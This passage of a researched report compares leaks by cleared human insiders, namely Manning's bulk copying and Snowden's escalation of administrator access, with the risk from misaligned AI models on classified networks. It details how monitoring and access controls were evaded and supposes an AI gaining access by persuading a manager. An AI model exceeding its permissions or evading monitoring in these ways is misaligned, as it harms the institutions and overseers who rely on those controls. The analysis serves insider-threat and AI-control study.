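# What Cleared Insiders Achieved With Classified Access, From Manning to Teixeira, and What It Implies for AI Models

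## Clearances, classified networks and the comparison with AI models

In security, an insider is a person or system that an organisation has trusted with access and that can use this access to harm it, on purpose or not. Three of the best-known insiders of recent decades worked inside the United States military or intelligence services. Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst, Edward Snowden was a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and Jack Teixeira was an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. Each passed classified material to people who had no right to it, but none took control of a weapon or gave an order that troops obeyed.

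AI models now run on classified networks. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists deployments on networks of the US Department of War, as the Defense Department has called itself since 2025. If one of these models were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers or users did not intend, it could be argued that the harm would stop at disclosure, as it did with Manning, Snowden and Teixeira, because the institution set the limits on what they could do and would set the same limits for a model. The opposing argument is that a model works faster than an analyst, can run as many copies at once, and may have technical skills that most analysts lack. Which argument is stronger depends partly on what "access" gave the three leakers, since the word covers several different things.

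### Clearance, need to know, account and command

A clearance is an official finding that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. The levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, for information whose disclosure officials expect to cause "damage", "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, respectively. Before an agency grants a clearance, investigators check the applicant's finances, criminal record, foreign contacts and so on. The finding is a judgement about the person and does not settle which documents that person should see.

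A separate rule, need to know, limits cleared people to the information their duties require. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which set up a uniform system for classified information, made need to know one of three conditions for access, along with a finding of eligibility and a signed nondisclosure agreement. An older order, *Access to Classified Information* (Federal Register, 1995), distinguishes a "need for access" to a whole level of classified information from a need to know specific information, and leaves the decision about specific information to whoever already holds it. An officer may therefore need Top Secret access for her job but not be permitted to read a particular Top Secret file.

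Need to know is fairly simple to enforce with paper, because a colleague has the folder and can refuse to hand it over. On a shared network, an administrator decides once who can open a site or a folder, and everyone on that list can then open everything in it, whether or not their work calls for it. The 2009 order also requires agency heads to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the conditions. Officials therefore have to balance need to know against sharing, and the balance depends a good deal on how finely they set the permissions.

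A network account is a third thing, which lets a person log in to a particular system. What they can open there depends on how administrators have set it up. A cleared translator who works only on paper may have no account.

Command authority is the recognised right to give orders that forces will carry out. It comes with an appointment in the chain of command, which runs from the President through the Secretary to the commanders of units. A sergeant who analyses intelligence for a brigade can hold a Top Secret clearance, have accounts on the classified networks and need to know exactly where the enemy's guns are, but she still cannot order the brigade's artillery to fire at them. Her colonel can, even without a network account. The sergeant's clearance, need to know and accounts determine only what she may read. The 2009 order similarly defines access as the "ability or opportunity to gain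 knowledge of classified information", and nothing in that definition concerns giving instructions.

Access to classified information and authority to give orders are not fully separate in practice. Command-and-control software runs over the same Secret network on which analysts read reports, and commanders base decisions partly on what analysts send them. Someone without authority could try to forge an order or put a false report in front of someone who has it. How far either attempt got would depend on the checks between the message and the weapon, which a clearance does not affect.

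### SIPRNet, JWICS and the public internet

The military uses separate networks for different levels of classified information. SIPRNet carries information up to Secret, and the Nautilus Institute, a security research organisation, describes it as the Defense Department's classified version of the civilian internet. It uses the same protocols and offers web pages and email, much like a large office intranet. The State Department has used it too. During the Iraq war, SIPRNet hosted a forum called CAVNET, where soldiers shared tactics and techniques.

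JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries Top Secret and "compartmented" intelligence, which officials divide into compartments, each with its own list of approved readers. It began as the core network of the military intelligence community. In the Department of War's *Intelligence Communications System Gets Tech Refresh*, Suzanne White, then deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said its use had since spread. Users had come to treat it as "the daily system", she said, and some stayed on it because switching back and forth to SIPRNet was a nuisance. This convenience draws routine work, and the people who do it, onto the network that holds the most sensitive material.

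Neither network is open to the public internet. Encryption devices keep the classified traffic separate, even where it shares cables with other traffic, and someone at a SIPRNet workstation cannot simply open a public website or send a file to a private address. This is a strong defence against a hacker abroad, who has no ordinary route in. It does much less against an insider, who already has access and only has to get the material out, on a disc, on paper or in their head. A model cannot physically carry anything out, so the same separation might contain it better than it contained a person, as long as nobody connects it to a system that can also reach the outside.

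The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, sets most of the rules for these systems. One of its directives requires agencies to monitor user activity on every classified system, and on unclassified systems that hold information about weapons or military operations, according to the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024). *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems* (Hernandez, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 re-established the committee under the director of the NSA and told it to set baseline security requirements for all such systems.

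### Ordinary and privileged users

Two people with the same clearance on the same network can have very different abilities there. An ordinary user can open the files their permissions allow and change a few of them, mostly their own. A privileged user, usually a system administrator, has an account that can reach or change far more because the job requires it. For example, whoever backs up a file server has to be able to copy every file on it, but may have no need to know the contents of any of them.

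Privileged users such as administrators can also delete data, lock colleagues out or switch off a service, and they can sometimes erase the logs that would show who did it. An ordinary analyst with a grievance can mostly just copy what is on the screen. Manning had an analyst's access and Snowden an administrator's, which is one reason to treat their cases separately.

The line between the two kinds of user also moves over time. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a comparison of human and AI insiders, Martin and Mercer (2025) observe that insiders typically acquire access beyond what their role gives them. Some seek it deliberately, while others keep old permissions that nobody cancelled when they changed jobs, which security staff call privilege creep. Martin and Mercer think an AI system could also acquire extra access, for instance by persuading a manager that it cannot finish its tasks without it.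 If they are right, a model's initial permissions are a poor guide to what it will be able to reach a year later.

### Three kinds of harm

Information security sorts harm into three kinds, which textbooks call loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability. In plainer words:

- Loss of secrecy: the enemy reads the route of tomorrow's supply convoy.
- Loss of correctness: someone alters the coordinates in a target list, and the guns hit the wrong village.
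- Loss of availability: the system that shows where friendly units are goes dark an hour before an attack.

Disclosure, or passing protected information to someone not entitled to it, belongs under the loss of secrecy. Sabotage, or damaging, altering or disabling systems or data rather than copying them, covers the loss of correctness and the loss of availability. Seizing a weapon has no heading of its own. It is closest to a loss of correctness, because the weapon would be acting on an unauthorized instruction. The headings also don't rank harms by severity. A leaked list of informants can get people killed, while a crashed server may interrupt work for only an afternoon.

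The 2009 order, as published by the Information Security Oversight Office, covers all three. Agencies must set procedures so that computer systems holding classified information keep out unauthorised people, preserve the integrity of the information and make it as available as practicable to those who qualify. Yet the order defines "damage to the national security" only as harm from unauthorised disclosure. The clearance system reflects this focus on secrecy. It mainly assesses whether a person will keep secrets, which is a somewhat different question from whether they can be trusted to run a server without damaging it.

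### What officials mean by an insider threat

The official definition of an insider threat covers more than leaking. In the usual wording, given in the *insider threat* entry of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary, it is the threat that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. The harm can come through espionage, terrorism, unauthorised disclosure or "the loss or degradation of departmental resources or capabilities". In 2011 Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which requires every executive agency with access to classified information to run a programme for detecting and preventing insider threats. A White House policy of November 2012 added 26 minimum standards. These apply to contractors' cleared staff as well as to government employees.

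That last phrase covers the corrupted database and the disabled network. Other official versions are more explicit. A fact sheet from the National Insider Threat Task Force, which Obama's order set up to build the national programme, names sabotage. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also includes sabotage, along with corruption and workplace violence. DISA's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2024 Insider Threat*, annual security training for military staff from the agency that runs the department's networks, includes "data modification" and "kinetic actions", a military term for physical force.

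When the 2012 policy became public, the Federation of American Scientists' *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists* objected that putting all three in a single category allowed the government to turn its spy-hunters and counterterrorism specialists on suspected leakers. The broad definition matters for the comparison with AI models because it shows that officials thought an insider could do more than leak. It is evidence of what worried them, but little evidence of how often such things happen.

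### Reasoning from past insiders

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate what will happen in a new one. Someone who wants to know how long a new kitchen will take can add up the stages in the builder's plan or ask six neighbours how long theirs took. The neighbours' answers are usually the better guide because they include delays the plan leaves out, such as late deliveries or a burst pipe. But they help only if the kitchens are alike. If the neighbours live in new houses and this kitchen has two-hundred-year-old walls, their average will mislead.

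The trusted insiders who turned against the wishes of the United States government disclosed secrets and seized nothing, but there are too few of them to support the hope that a misaligned AI model with similar access would do no worse. Suppose that every such insider had the same chance, *p*, of getting beyond disclosure, independently of the others. The chance that three in a row would fail to do so is (1 − *p*)³, which does not fall below 5 per cent until *p* is about 63 per cent, so three cases cannot rule out much. They are not a random sample either, since public leaks are noticed and a quietly altered record may not be. Martin and Mercer warn more generally that capable insiders hide, and that organisations wrongly treat a lack of evidence as proof that nothing happened.

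The argument from these cases to AI models is stronger if it is based on why Manning, Snowden and Teixeira got no further. If the reason is that being able to read a network gives no power to command, the same limit would apply to a model. If they lacked the skill or the time, or only wanted to disclose information, a model might not be limited in the same way.

Two recent works directly compare AI models with human insiders. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the risk from a misaligned model inside government can be "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. Martin and Mercer compare the two trait by trait and note that AI systems have less scope than people for physical sabotage, though they say this gap is shrinking quickly.

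## Manning: bulk copying from military networks, 2009 to 2013

Chelsea Manning, the earliest of the three leakers, had an ordinary user's account, and her job was largely to read what was on the classified networks. She enlisted in October 2007, under the name Bradley Manning, and trained as an all-source intelligence analyst, someone who combines reports of every kind for a commander. The Army gave her a clearance and, before she deployed, a higher one that covered compartmented intelligence. In October 2009 she went to Forward Operating Base Hammer in Iraq with a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division. Court papers list her as a private first class, near the bottom of the enlisted scale. She was 22 when she began sending files to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents.

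Manning admitted most of what she did in a long statement to her court-martial, *Statement in Support of Providence Inquiry* (2013), so little of it is in dispute. The Army Court of Criminal Appeals also set out the facts in its 2018 opinion, *United States v. Manning*, available on FindLaw. The two accounts differ on a few dates, and in hers Manning also defends her motives.

### How an analyst in Iraq could read diplomats' cables

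Manning had what she called unlimited access to two military databases, one for the war in Iraq and one for Afghanistan, each holding millions of records. Her superiors encouraged her to read as widely as possible so that she could make connections others might miss.

The State Department's cables, the reports that pass between embassies and Washington, were further from her duties. She could read them because policy changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks found that agencies' failure to share information had crippled efforts to prevent them, as Senator Collins recalled in her *Statement of Ranking Member Susan M. Collins* (2011). The government responded by connecting databases. Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's head of management, told the same Senate hearing that officials had asked technical experts to remove the barriers to sharing,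 and that agencies now had to "sort out what we share before determining how we share it" (*Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy*, 2011).

The State Department had put many of its cables in Net-Centric Diplomacy, a database on the Secret network SIPRNet. Whoever wrote a cable decided whether it went there by adding a caption. "SIPDIS" released it to the whole network, while "NODIS" restricted it to its named recipients, so the most sensitive cables were never in the database. In late December 2009, an email to everyone in Manning's section gave the link and told analysts to use the cables in their work.

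In their *Joint Statement for the Record*, two Pentagon officials, Takai and Ferguson (2011), said SIPRNet then had between 400,000 and 500,000 Defense Department users at about 2,000 sites. They named the amount of data open to users "with little or no access controls" as a major cause of the leak. Ferguson told senators, "We took a risk", according to Nextgov's *DOD hurt by speed, agility to access info, official says* (2011). In practice, a cable's caption and a reader's Secret-level account determined access, and nobody judged whether that particular reader needed to know. Manning's higher clearance made little difference, since all the large sets she took came from SIPRNet.

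### What she took

The five main sets appear below. The war logs are short reports of single events, such as a roadside bomb or a firefight. The war log counts come from The Washington Times (2017), the cable count from WikiLeaks (2011) and the number of Guantanamo files from the appeals court.

| Material | Amount | Upload, by Manning's account | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq war log | over 400,000 records | 3 February 2010 | October 2010 |
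| Afghan war log | over 90,000 records | 3 February 2010 | July 2010 |
| Video of a US helicopter attack in Baghdad in 2007 | one video | about 21 February 2010 | 5 April 2010 |
| Assessments of Guantanamo detainees | about 700 | 8 March 2010 | 25 April 2011 |
| State Department cables | 251,287 | about 10 April 2010 | from 28 November 2010 |

The helicopter crew in the video killed two employees of the Reuters news agency. Manning also sent one cable about Iceland's banking dispute with Britain and the Netherlands, an Army counterintelligence report on WikiLeaks itself, and records of the military's investigation of a 2009 airstrike in Afghanistan that reportedly killed up to 150 civilians. In May 2010 she copied about 74,000 military email addresses from an unclassified network, but prosecutors offered no evidence that she passed them on.

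### From query to disc to upload

Manning first copied the war logs to make a routine backup, as she had been trained to do, because computers in the field crashed often and the connection to SIPRNet was slow. In late December 2009 and early January 2010 she exported the event reports from both databases, a month of data at a time, while she did other work. Each database took about a week. She compressed the files with a free program that she had downloaded from the unclassified network and carried across on a disc, and everything fitted on one rewritable CD. She labelled the CD and left it in the secure facility's conference room, where other analysts could use it.

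On 8 January she carried the CD out in her uniform pocket at the end of her shift and copied the files to her own laptop in her living quarters. She returned the disc at the start of her next shift. She moved the files to a camera's memory card and took them home to Maryland on leave. She telephoned the *Washington Post*, where she felt the reporter did not take her seriously, and left a message at the *New York Times*, which did not reply. On 3 February she uploaded the files through WikiLeaks' submission page using Tor, software that hides where a connection comes from.

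Manning needed another method for the cables, because users of the State Department's portal had to find and download each one by hand. She put Wget, a free program that automatically downloads files from a list of links, on her SIPRNet workstation. She had already used it for the Guantanamo files. From 28 March to 9 April she ran it in the background and collected about 250,000 cables, close to 20,000 a day. She took them out on a CD and uploaded them to a folder that WikiLeaks had set aside for her. In May she also downloaded the newest cables, but that file was corrupted.

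Manning had permission to open every cable she downloaded with Wget. The appeals court upheld her conviction for exceeding authorised access because the program bypassed the portal and contacted the server directly, and because the terms of use she had signed prohibited unauthorised software. If she had clicked through the portal for each cable, the judges wrote, the case "would present a different issue". The court rejected Manning's argument that only technical restrictions on access count. In practice, though, no technical control enforced the limit, and a rule of that kind restrains a person or a model only as long as they choose to obey it.

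In March 2010 Manning also asked Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, to help her get past SIPRNet's security so that she could move around the network anonymously. The court describes no documents that she obtained this way.

Another episode, known from Manning's own account, shows the limits of an analyst's influence. In February 2010 the Iraqi Federal Police detained fifteen people for printing "anti-Iraqi literature", and an officer told her to find out who they were. An interpreter translated the text, which was a scholarly critique of corruption in the prime minister's cabinet. She took this to the operations centre, where officers told her to "drop it" and help the police find more print shops. She thought the police were likely to torture such detainees, but she had no authority to stop the cooperation, so she sent the file to WikiLeaks, hoping for press coverage before the election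 on 7 March. WikiLeaks did not publish it. She had the information and a strong motive, but she could change the outcome only by getting someone else to act. She might have tried to slant her reports, but none of her convictions was for altering or deleting a record.

### The informant and the unread logs

The Army's own monitoring did not catch Manning, even after the documents began to appear. WikiLeaks posted the Iceland cable within hours of receiving it in February, the counterintelligence report in March and the helicopter video in April. When one of her supervisors doubted that the video was genuine, Manning emailed the supervisor links to the military's copy and the published one for comparison. Manning lost her access to the secure facility on 8 May only because of an altercation.

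On 20 May she began an encrypted chat with Adrian Lamo, a computer hacker, and told him what she had done. Lamo reported her on 25 May, and around 30 May the Army confined her at the base, nearly five months after she first carried out a disc.

The State Department's server logged the time of every successful request for a cable and the address of the computer that made it. Staff reviewed the logs about once a quarter, typically to see how many organisations were using the database, according to a department manager's evidence in Janek's *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013). Army investigators collected the logs on 15 June, after the arrest. The discs had not attracted attention either. Manning told Lamo that she would bring in a CD with a label such as "Lady Gaga", erase the music and write data over it, and that everyone carried discs in and out. Takai and Ferguson reported that two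 internal reviews had found that units in the field relied too heavily on removable media, and that the Defense Department had little ability to detect unusual behaviour on its classified networks.

Publication would probably have led investigators to the logs eventually, but secretly selling the cables to a foreign service might not have.

### The damage assessment of June 2011

On 29 July 2010, days after WikiLeaks published the Afghan log, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the Defense Intelligence Agency to set up an Information Review Task Force. It began with about 80 people working around the clock. According to the official statements in O'Brien (2012), *Damage Assessments*, they started with about 400 keyword searches and planned to read every document afterwards. More than 20 agencies, including the FBI, CIA and NSA, eventually reviewed line by line more than 740,000 pages that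 they knew or believed WikiLeaks had.

The task force finished its report on 15 June 2011, and BuzzFeed News obtained a copy in 2017 through a freedom of information lawsuit. It is 107 pages long, but the government blacked out more than half of it before release, so the public has only part of the findings:

- On Iraq, the task force judged "with high confidence" that the leak would have "no direct personal impact on current and former U.S. leadership in Iraq".
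- On Afghanistan, it expected no "significant impact" on US operations, but it saw the potential for "serious damage" to informants, the Afghan population, and American and NATO intelligence gathering.
- It thought the gravest effect would probably be on the lives of Afghans, Iraqis and other foreigners who had cooperated with the United States.

BuzzFeed News summarised the report as finding the disclosures "largely insignificant", with no real harm to American interests. That summary goes further than the passages it quoted. The finding on Iraq covers a small group of American leaders but not soldiers or Iraqi informants. On Afghanistan, the task force referred to "serious damage", which is the threshold for Secret, so it broadly agreed with the original classification. In 2019 BuzzFeed News published more of the government's files in *Here Are The Never-Before-Seen US Government Damage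 Reports*, including a June 2011 executive summary stating that the lives of cooperating foreigners "have been placed at increased risk".

The same files contain *Red Team Analysis of IZ Wikileaks*, a January 2011 study by the Joint IED Defeat Organization, the military body that worked against roadside bombs. The organization's staff used software to examine 111,000 leaked records about bombs in Iraq and had experienced readers check a random sample of 1,890. The software classed about 40 per cent of the records as compromising, and the readers about 36 per cent. The software rated 13 per cent of all the records as high severity, for example because a record revealed how the coalition collected intelligence. It rated another 10 per cent as low severity because they disclosed tactics that insurgents could easily see for themselves and could not easily counter. The staff also predicted that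 releasing local people's names would lead to more intimidation or assassination.

WikiLeaks' editing affected that risk. The Christian Science Monitor's *Wikileaks Iraq documents not as damaging as Pentagon feared* reports that before the Iraq log came out, the Pentagon identified more than 300 Iraqis whom publication might endanger, and that it later found WikiLeaks had removed their names. A spokesman replied that WikiLeaks still had the unedited files. The Afghan documents did contain the names of cooperating Afghans, as Gates told the Senate in August 2010. Once Manning had uploaded the files, the danger to those people depended largely on decisions she could not control.

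### Deaths, diplomacy and the trial

In March 2011 Takai and Ferguson told the Senate that the leaks had "endangered the lives of individuals" who had sought to cooperate with the United States. Manning's lawyers said before the trial that the government's own review had reached a different conclusion. According to their witness list, which O'Brien reproduced, they expected Gates to testify that the Defense Department could not point to anyone in Afghanistan or Iraq whom the documents had harmed. The Army refused their request to depose Gates. Prosecutors quoted selectively from the task force report during the court-martial, while defence lawyers were not allowed to read it.

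At the 2013 sentencing hearing, Brigadier General Robert Carr, who had led the task force, testified that he knew of no specific person whom an enemy had killed because of the disclosures. He mentioned an Afghan whose killing the Taliban had linked to the leaks, but acknowledged that the man's name was not in the documents. Carr's testimony makes it unlikely that the leaks caused large numbers of deaths that the task force could have traced. It does not establish that nobody died, because an informant's murder might easily go unconnected to a leaked file. The official warnings were mostly about risk, and neither side could show how much harm had resulted.

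The cables were the main source of diplomatic harm. They contained candid judgements about foreign governments that American diplomats then had to deal with. The State Department set up a working group that ran day and night and another to review the risks to individuals, and it briefed Congress on the "international fallout". But in November 2010 Gates called some descriptions of the harm to foreign policy "fairly significantly overwrought". Manning expected the cables to embarrass officials, though she said they were the only set she could not be sure was harmless to the country. In response to the leak, the department disconnected the cable database from SIPRNet, so soldiers who had been using it properly also lost access.

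Manning pleaded guilty to some offences, and a military judge convicted her of most of the rest, including six counts under the Espionage Act, five of stealing government records and one of computer fraud. The judge acquitted her of the most serious charge, aiding the enemy, which required proof that she knew she was giving intelligence to an enemy. Prosecutors could point out that she had read the Army's report on WikiLeaks, which warned that insurgents could use what the site published. But when she raised the possibility of selling the information to Russia or China, she told Lamo she hadn't done so because it "belongs in the public domain".

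The judge sentenced Manning to 35 years in prison and a dishonourable discharge, and took 112 days off the prison term because her jailers had kept her under harsher conditions than necessary. In January 2017 President Obama commuted the term to time served plus 120 days, and she left prison that May. In 2018 the appeals court reduced one conviction, which concerned the value of the email addresses, and upheld the rest.

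### What the government changed

The quickest fix was to stop people writing data to discs. By March 2011 the Defense Department had disabled disc writing on about 88 per cent of its SIPRNet computers, kept the rest under strict controls such as requiring two people to be present, and begun installing software that would report each attempt to copy data. It also planned to issue smart cards to 500,000 users by the end of 2012, so that administrators could see who had opened what. Ferguson admitted that some battlefield networks, a patchwork of different systems, still lacked the new software. The State Department considered a searchable index that would show only details such as a cable's subject line, so analysts would have had to request the text through their own agency.

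Takai and Ferguson wrote that administrators could use finer permissions to keep a financial analyst away from most intelligence, but that a general intelligence analyst would "still need to have access to enormous amounts of data" to do the job. An AI model doing the same work for the military would need similar access.

*Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011), which Obama issued in October 2011, led to the first national insider threat programme. It created a steering committee of senior officials and an Insider Threat Task Force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The task force had a year to write minimum standards, binding on the whole executive branch, and was to check independently whether agencies met them. Each agency that used classified networks had to assess itself every year and appoint a senior official to oversee this work. The task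 force was also to bring together security, counterintelligence and the monitoring of users. For Manning's downloads, such monitoring would have meant someone reading the server logs for signs of misuse. The order barred the new bodies from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect.

The order made the Secretary of Defense and the director of the NSA jointly responsible for technical safeguards on classified networks. Within two years, Edward Snowden had taken an even larger set of documents from the NSA.

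## Snowden: what an administrator could reach at the NSA, 2012 to 2016

Edward Snowden worked at the NSA mainly as a systems administrator, so he could reach more than an analyst such as Manning could, and moving files in bulk was part of his job. The facts of his case are harder to establish than Manning's because he has lived in Russia since June 2013, no court has tried him, and he has never given a judge a detailed statement as Manning did. The fullest official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), which the government released with long passages blacked out. The committee's staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers. They learned the co-workers' views from officials who had read reports of interviews with those co-workers. Snowden and the journalists who received his documents dispute much of the review.

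### From the CIA to Hawaii

Snowden joined the CIA in 2006 as a computer and communications technician. A supervisor there wrote that Snowden "does not recognize the chain of command". In 2009 he moved to a contractor that Dell bought that year, and Dell placed him at NSA sites as an administrator.

Before Snowden started, the NSA looked him up in the clearance database that the intelligence agencies share and found nothing against him. According to the House Intelligence Committee, the NSA checked a few weeks too early to find an entry that led the CIA to refuse him access to its information in 2010, when Dell tried to place him on a CIA contract. A routine reinvestigation in 2011 also found nothing, but the investigators never spoke to his CIA supervisors. The committee could not say whether the NSA would have acted differently had it known about the entry.

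In March 2012 Snowden moved to the NSA's centre in Hawaii, still as a Dell administrator. A year later he joined another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, as an analyst of foreign networks and hackers. In May 2013 he told his supervisor he needed leave for medical treatment and flew to Hong Kong. *The Guardian* published the first story from his documents on 5 June. He flew to Moscow on 23 June, and Russia granted him asylum on 1 August.

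### What an administrator could do by accident

In June 2012 Snowden installed a software update on a group of servers that supported NSA field sites. The update was meant to fix a security flaw, but it crashed the servers, and several sites lost network access. A senior manager emailed the administrators to ask who had installed it. Snowden copied his reply to an executive several levels up, and the official who managed his contract reprimanded him.

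The House Intelligence Committee told this story to portray Snowden as a disgruntled employee, but it also shows what his account could do. A contractor without much seniority had cut several NSA sites off from the network by mistake. An administrator could presumably have cut them off more thoroughly if he had done it deliberately, and Snowden had that opportunity for about a year.

The committee says that he began mass downloading on 12 July 2012, about two weeks after the reprimand. Snowden has said that his "breaking point" was in March 2013, when James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, gave Congress a misleading answer about surveillance. According to emptywheel's *Working Thread* (2016), a critical blogger's notes on the report, Snowden's reply about the July date is that he was moving files from Maryland to Hawaii for work. The Department of Defense Inspector General,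 whose staff audited the NSA's security in 2016, dates the removal of documents from August 2012. The committee also reports that in early December 2012 Snowden wrote to the journalist Glenn Greenwald under a false name and asked for a way to send him documents securely. This matters more than the exact start date because it means he was preparing to disclose something about three months before Clapper testified.

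### How access led to more access

Snowden began by using programs that automatically copy large numbers of web pages, much as Manning had done with the cables. The NSA kept these programs on its classified networks so that administrators could move files over slow connections. He used them to collect internal pages of the NSA and other intelligence agencies. The committee says that none of his methods required advanced computer skills.

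Up to this point he was copying pages he could already open on the networks. He then used his administrator's privileges to search other employees' personal network drives and copied what interested him. He still could not open some material, so he asked several colleagues for their login credentials. One of them later lost his clearance and resigned. This sequence closely fits Martin and Mercer's observation that insiders tend to acquire access beyond their role. Only the second step depended on his technical privileges. The first was possible because the network was open, and the third because his colleagues trusted him.

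His job also hid what he was doing. When a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's own drive held far more data than most people's and asked why, Snowden gave an explanation that matched his duties. The NSA's alerts for abnormal traffic did not go off either, because his work involved transferring large amounts of data between servers. The committee says he also exploited a gap in how the agency monitored one type of workstation, though the government has blacked out most of the details.

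Physical arrangements slowed him down a little. At Booz Allen he could open more documents than before, but his new desk did not have the kind of workstation he had used to get files out. He had to go back after hours to his old desk, in a building twenty minutes' drive away, where he no longer had any work to do.

### The post in the hacking division

In September 2012 Snowden took a test for a job in Tailored Access Operations, the NSA division that broke into foreign computer networks. The House Intelligence Committee says he passed after finding the test and its answers among the documents he had taken. The division offered him a job paying around $70,000. He thought he deserved a grade that paid nearly $120,000, and did not take the job.

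Barton Gellman, one of the four journalists to whom Snowden gave documents, doubts the story about the test. His *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*, published by The Century Foundation, notes that the military routinely gives this exam to new recruits and that Snowden was a certified systems engineer with years of experience. Gellman was responding to the committee's short summary. The full report, released three months later, cites a magazine article that quotes Rick Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director. The only public evidence for the claim is therefore the word of a senior official at the agency Snowden had embarrassed. The claim may be true, but nobody outside the government has been able to check it.

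If it is true, this is the most important episode in the case for judging how far an insider can go. Snowden would have used documents he could read to qualify for a job conducting operations. If he had taken it, he might have gained access to the agency's hacking tools and to foreign networks it had already entered. A hostile employee in that position could warn a target, damage a foreign system or use the tools on someone else. Supervisors would still have assigned and reviewed his operations, and it is not public how much a new recruit could do without their noticing.

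Nothing in the public record shows that Snowden tried to run an operation, falsify intelligence or deliberately disable a system. The blacked-out pages could contain such evidence, but this seems unlikely, because the committee had good reason to publicise sabotage and accused him of much smaller things. For example, its summary says he "doctored his performance evaluations" at the CIA. The full report explains that he changed the font. Gellman says Snowden was demonstrating a security hole with his supervisor's permission and did not alter the content.

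### What the figure of 1.5 million counts

The House committee says Snowden removed more than 1.5 million documents from NSANet, the agency's internal network, and JWICS, the Top Secret network that the intelligence agencies share. This figure is easily confused with several others. The Intercept's *Keith Alexander Unplugged* (2014) quotes the NSA's former director as saying the agency had no accurate way of counting what Snowden took, only "what he touched, what he may have downloaded". The table also uses figures from the Los Angeles Times' *NSA chief's legacy is shaped by big data, for better and worse* (2014), iTnews' *Snowden leaked 200,000 NSA documents* and Techdirt's *NSA Still Has No Idea How Many Documents Snowden Took*.

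| What the figure covers | Documents | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Opened, or possibly downloaded | more than 1 million | Alexander, in The Intercept |
| Opened | as many as 1.7 million | officials, in the Los Angeles Times |
| Removed | about 1.5 million | House Intelligence Committee |
| Taken, on an early estimate | 60,000 to 70,000 | Greenwald, in Techdirt |
| Given to reporters | 50,000 to 200,000 | Alexander, in iTnews |
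| Published or mentioned in the press by 19 August 2016 | under a tenth of one per cent of those removed | House Intelligence Committee |

After three years of reporting, the public had seen or heard of fewer than 1,500 documents, less than a tenth of one per cent of the 1.5 million.

In The Intercept, Greenwald called the government's higher figures a fabrication. Techdirt's *House Intel Committee Says Snowden's Not A Whistleblower* (2016) argued that 1.5 million was the number of files Snowden moved as part of his job. Clapper conceded some of this in June 2014, saying that Snowden "couldn't pull down" much of what he had looked at. But Clapper's revised estimate was still about 1.5 million, according to Newsweek's *How Much Did Snowden Take*. In that article, James Bamford, who has long written about the NSA, stressed that both the old and new totals were estimates. The inspector general's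 audit also gives 1.5 million, but only as background, and its staff had set out to check the reforms, not to count documents.

The 1.5 million figure is best read as the government's estimate of what Snowden copied, and it is probably high. He had spent months copying files as an NSA administrator, and afterwards the agency could reconstruct what he had reached but not reliably what he had taken.

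### The harm officials claimed

In July 2013 the Defense Intelligence Agency set up a second Information Review Task Force, modelled on the one that had studied Manning's documents, to find and assess the Defense Department material, other than the NSA's own, that Snowden had compromised. Its first assessment, in December 2013, called the scope of the compromised knowledge about American intelligence capabilities "staggering". The government has withheld almost all of the supporting pages.

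The department then reviewed all 1.5 million documents. By June 2016 it had identified 13 high-risk issues, eight of which concerned the department's capabilities in a redacted area. The House Intelligence Committee concluded that if Russia or China had this information, American troops would be at greater risk "in any future conflict". That harm would occur only if an adversary had the documents and a war followed. The review assumed that Snowden took everything he might have taken, and that someone hostile might obtain all of it. These assumptions are reasonable for a military planner deciding what to replace, but they are little evidence of what happened.

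The intelligence agencies took a narrower approach. They sorted the documents into three groups: those the press had disclosed, those Snowden would probably have collected along with them, and the rest. As of May 2016 they had no plans to assess the second and third groups, and the committee criticised them for this. Their findings are better evidence of actual harm, because foreign governments had certainly seen the published documents. In its unclassified summary, the committee says the disclosures led to "the loss of intelligence streams that had saved American lives" and sped up trends that were already making collection harder.

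Other officials made similar claims. When Alexander retired in March 2014, the Los Angeles Times reported that once-effective tactics had become nearly useless and that he expected a recovery to take five or ten years. Clapper said in 2016 that terrorist groups had become "very security-conscious", according to emptywheel's *James Clapper's Latest Effort to Fearmonger About Snowden's Damage* (2016). Ledgett said the NSA had spent tens of millions of dollars replacing machines to which Snowden had access, according to iTnews' *31k Snowden docs reveal gaps in NSA intelligence*, and the committee put the government's total repair spending so far at hundreds of millions. Much of this is plausible, though outsiders cannot examine the evidence for it. Alexander also predicted that people would die because of lost capabilities, but the public passages of the House report do not identify anyone who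 had.

At first, officials who did not know what Snowden had taken considered the possibility that he had compromised the communications networks behind the military's command-and-control system. By June 2014 they thought this fear "may have been too extreme", according to a newspaper column reprinted in Hot Air's *Snowden took less than previously thought, says James Clapper* (2014). "Compromised" probably meant that an enemy might learn how the networks worked, which could help it attack them, but such a compromise would not have let Snowden send a military order himself.

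### The rebuttals

The committee said that Snowden had been in contact with Russian intelligence services since he arrived in Moscow, which he denies. The Intercept reported when the full report came out that Snowden said one of the committee's sources was only speculating. That source was a Russian official who appeared to confirm that Snowden had shared secrets. The government has redacted the report's other evidence on the question. The public also cannot tell whether Snowden still had any documents when he reached Moscow.

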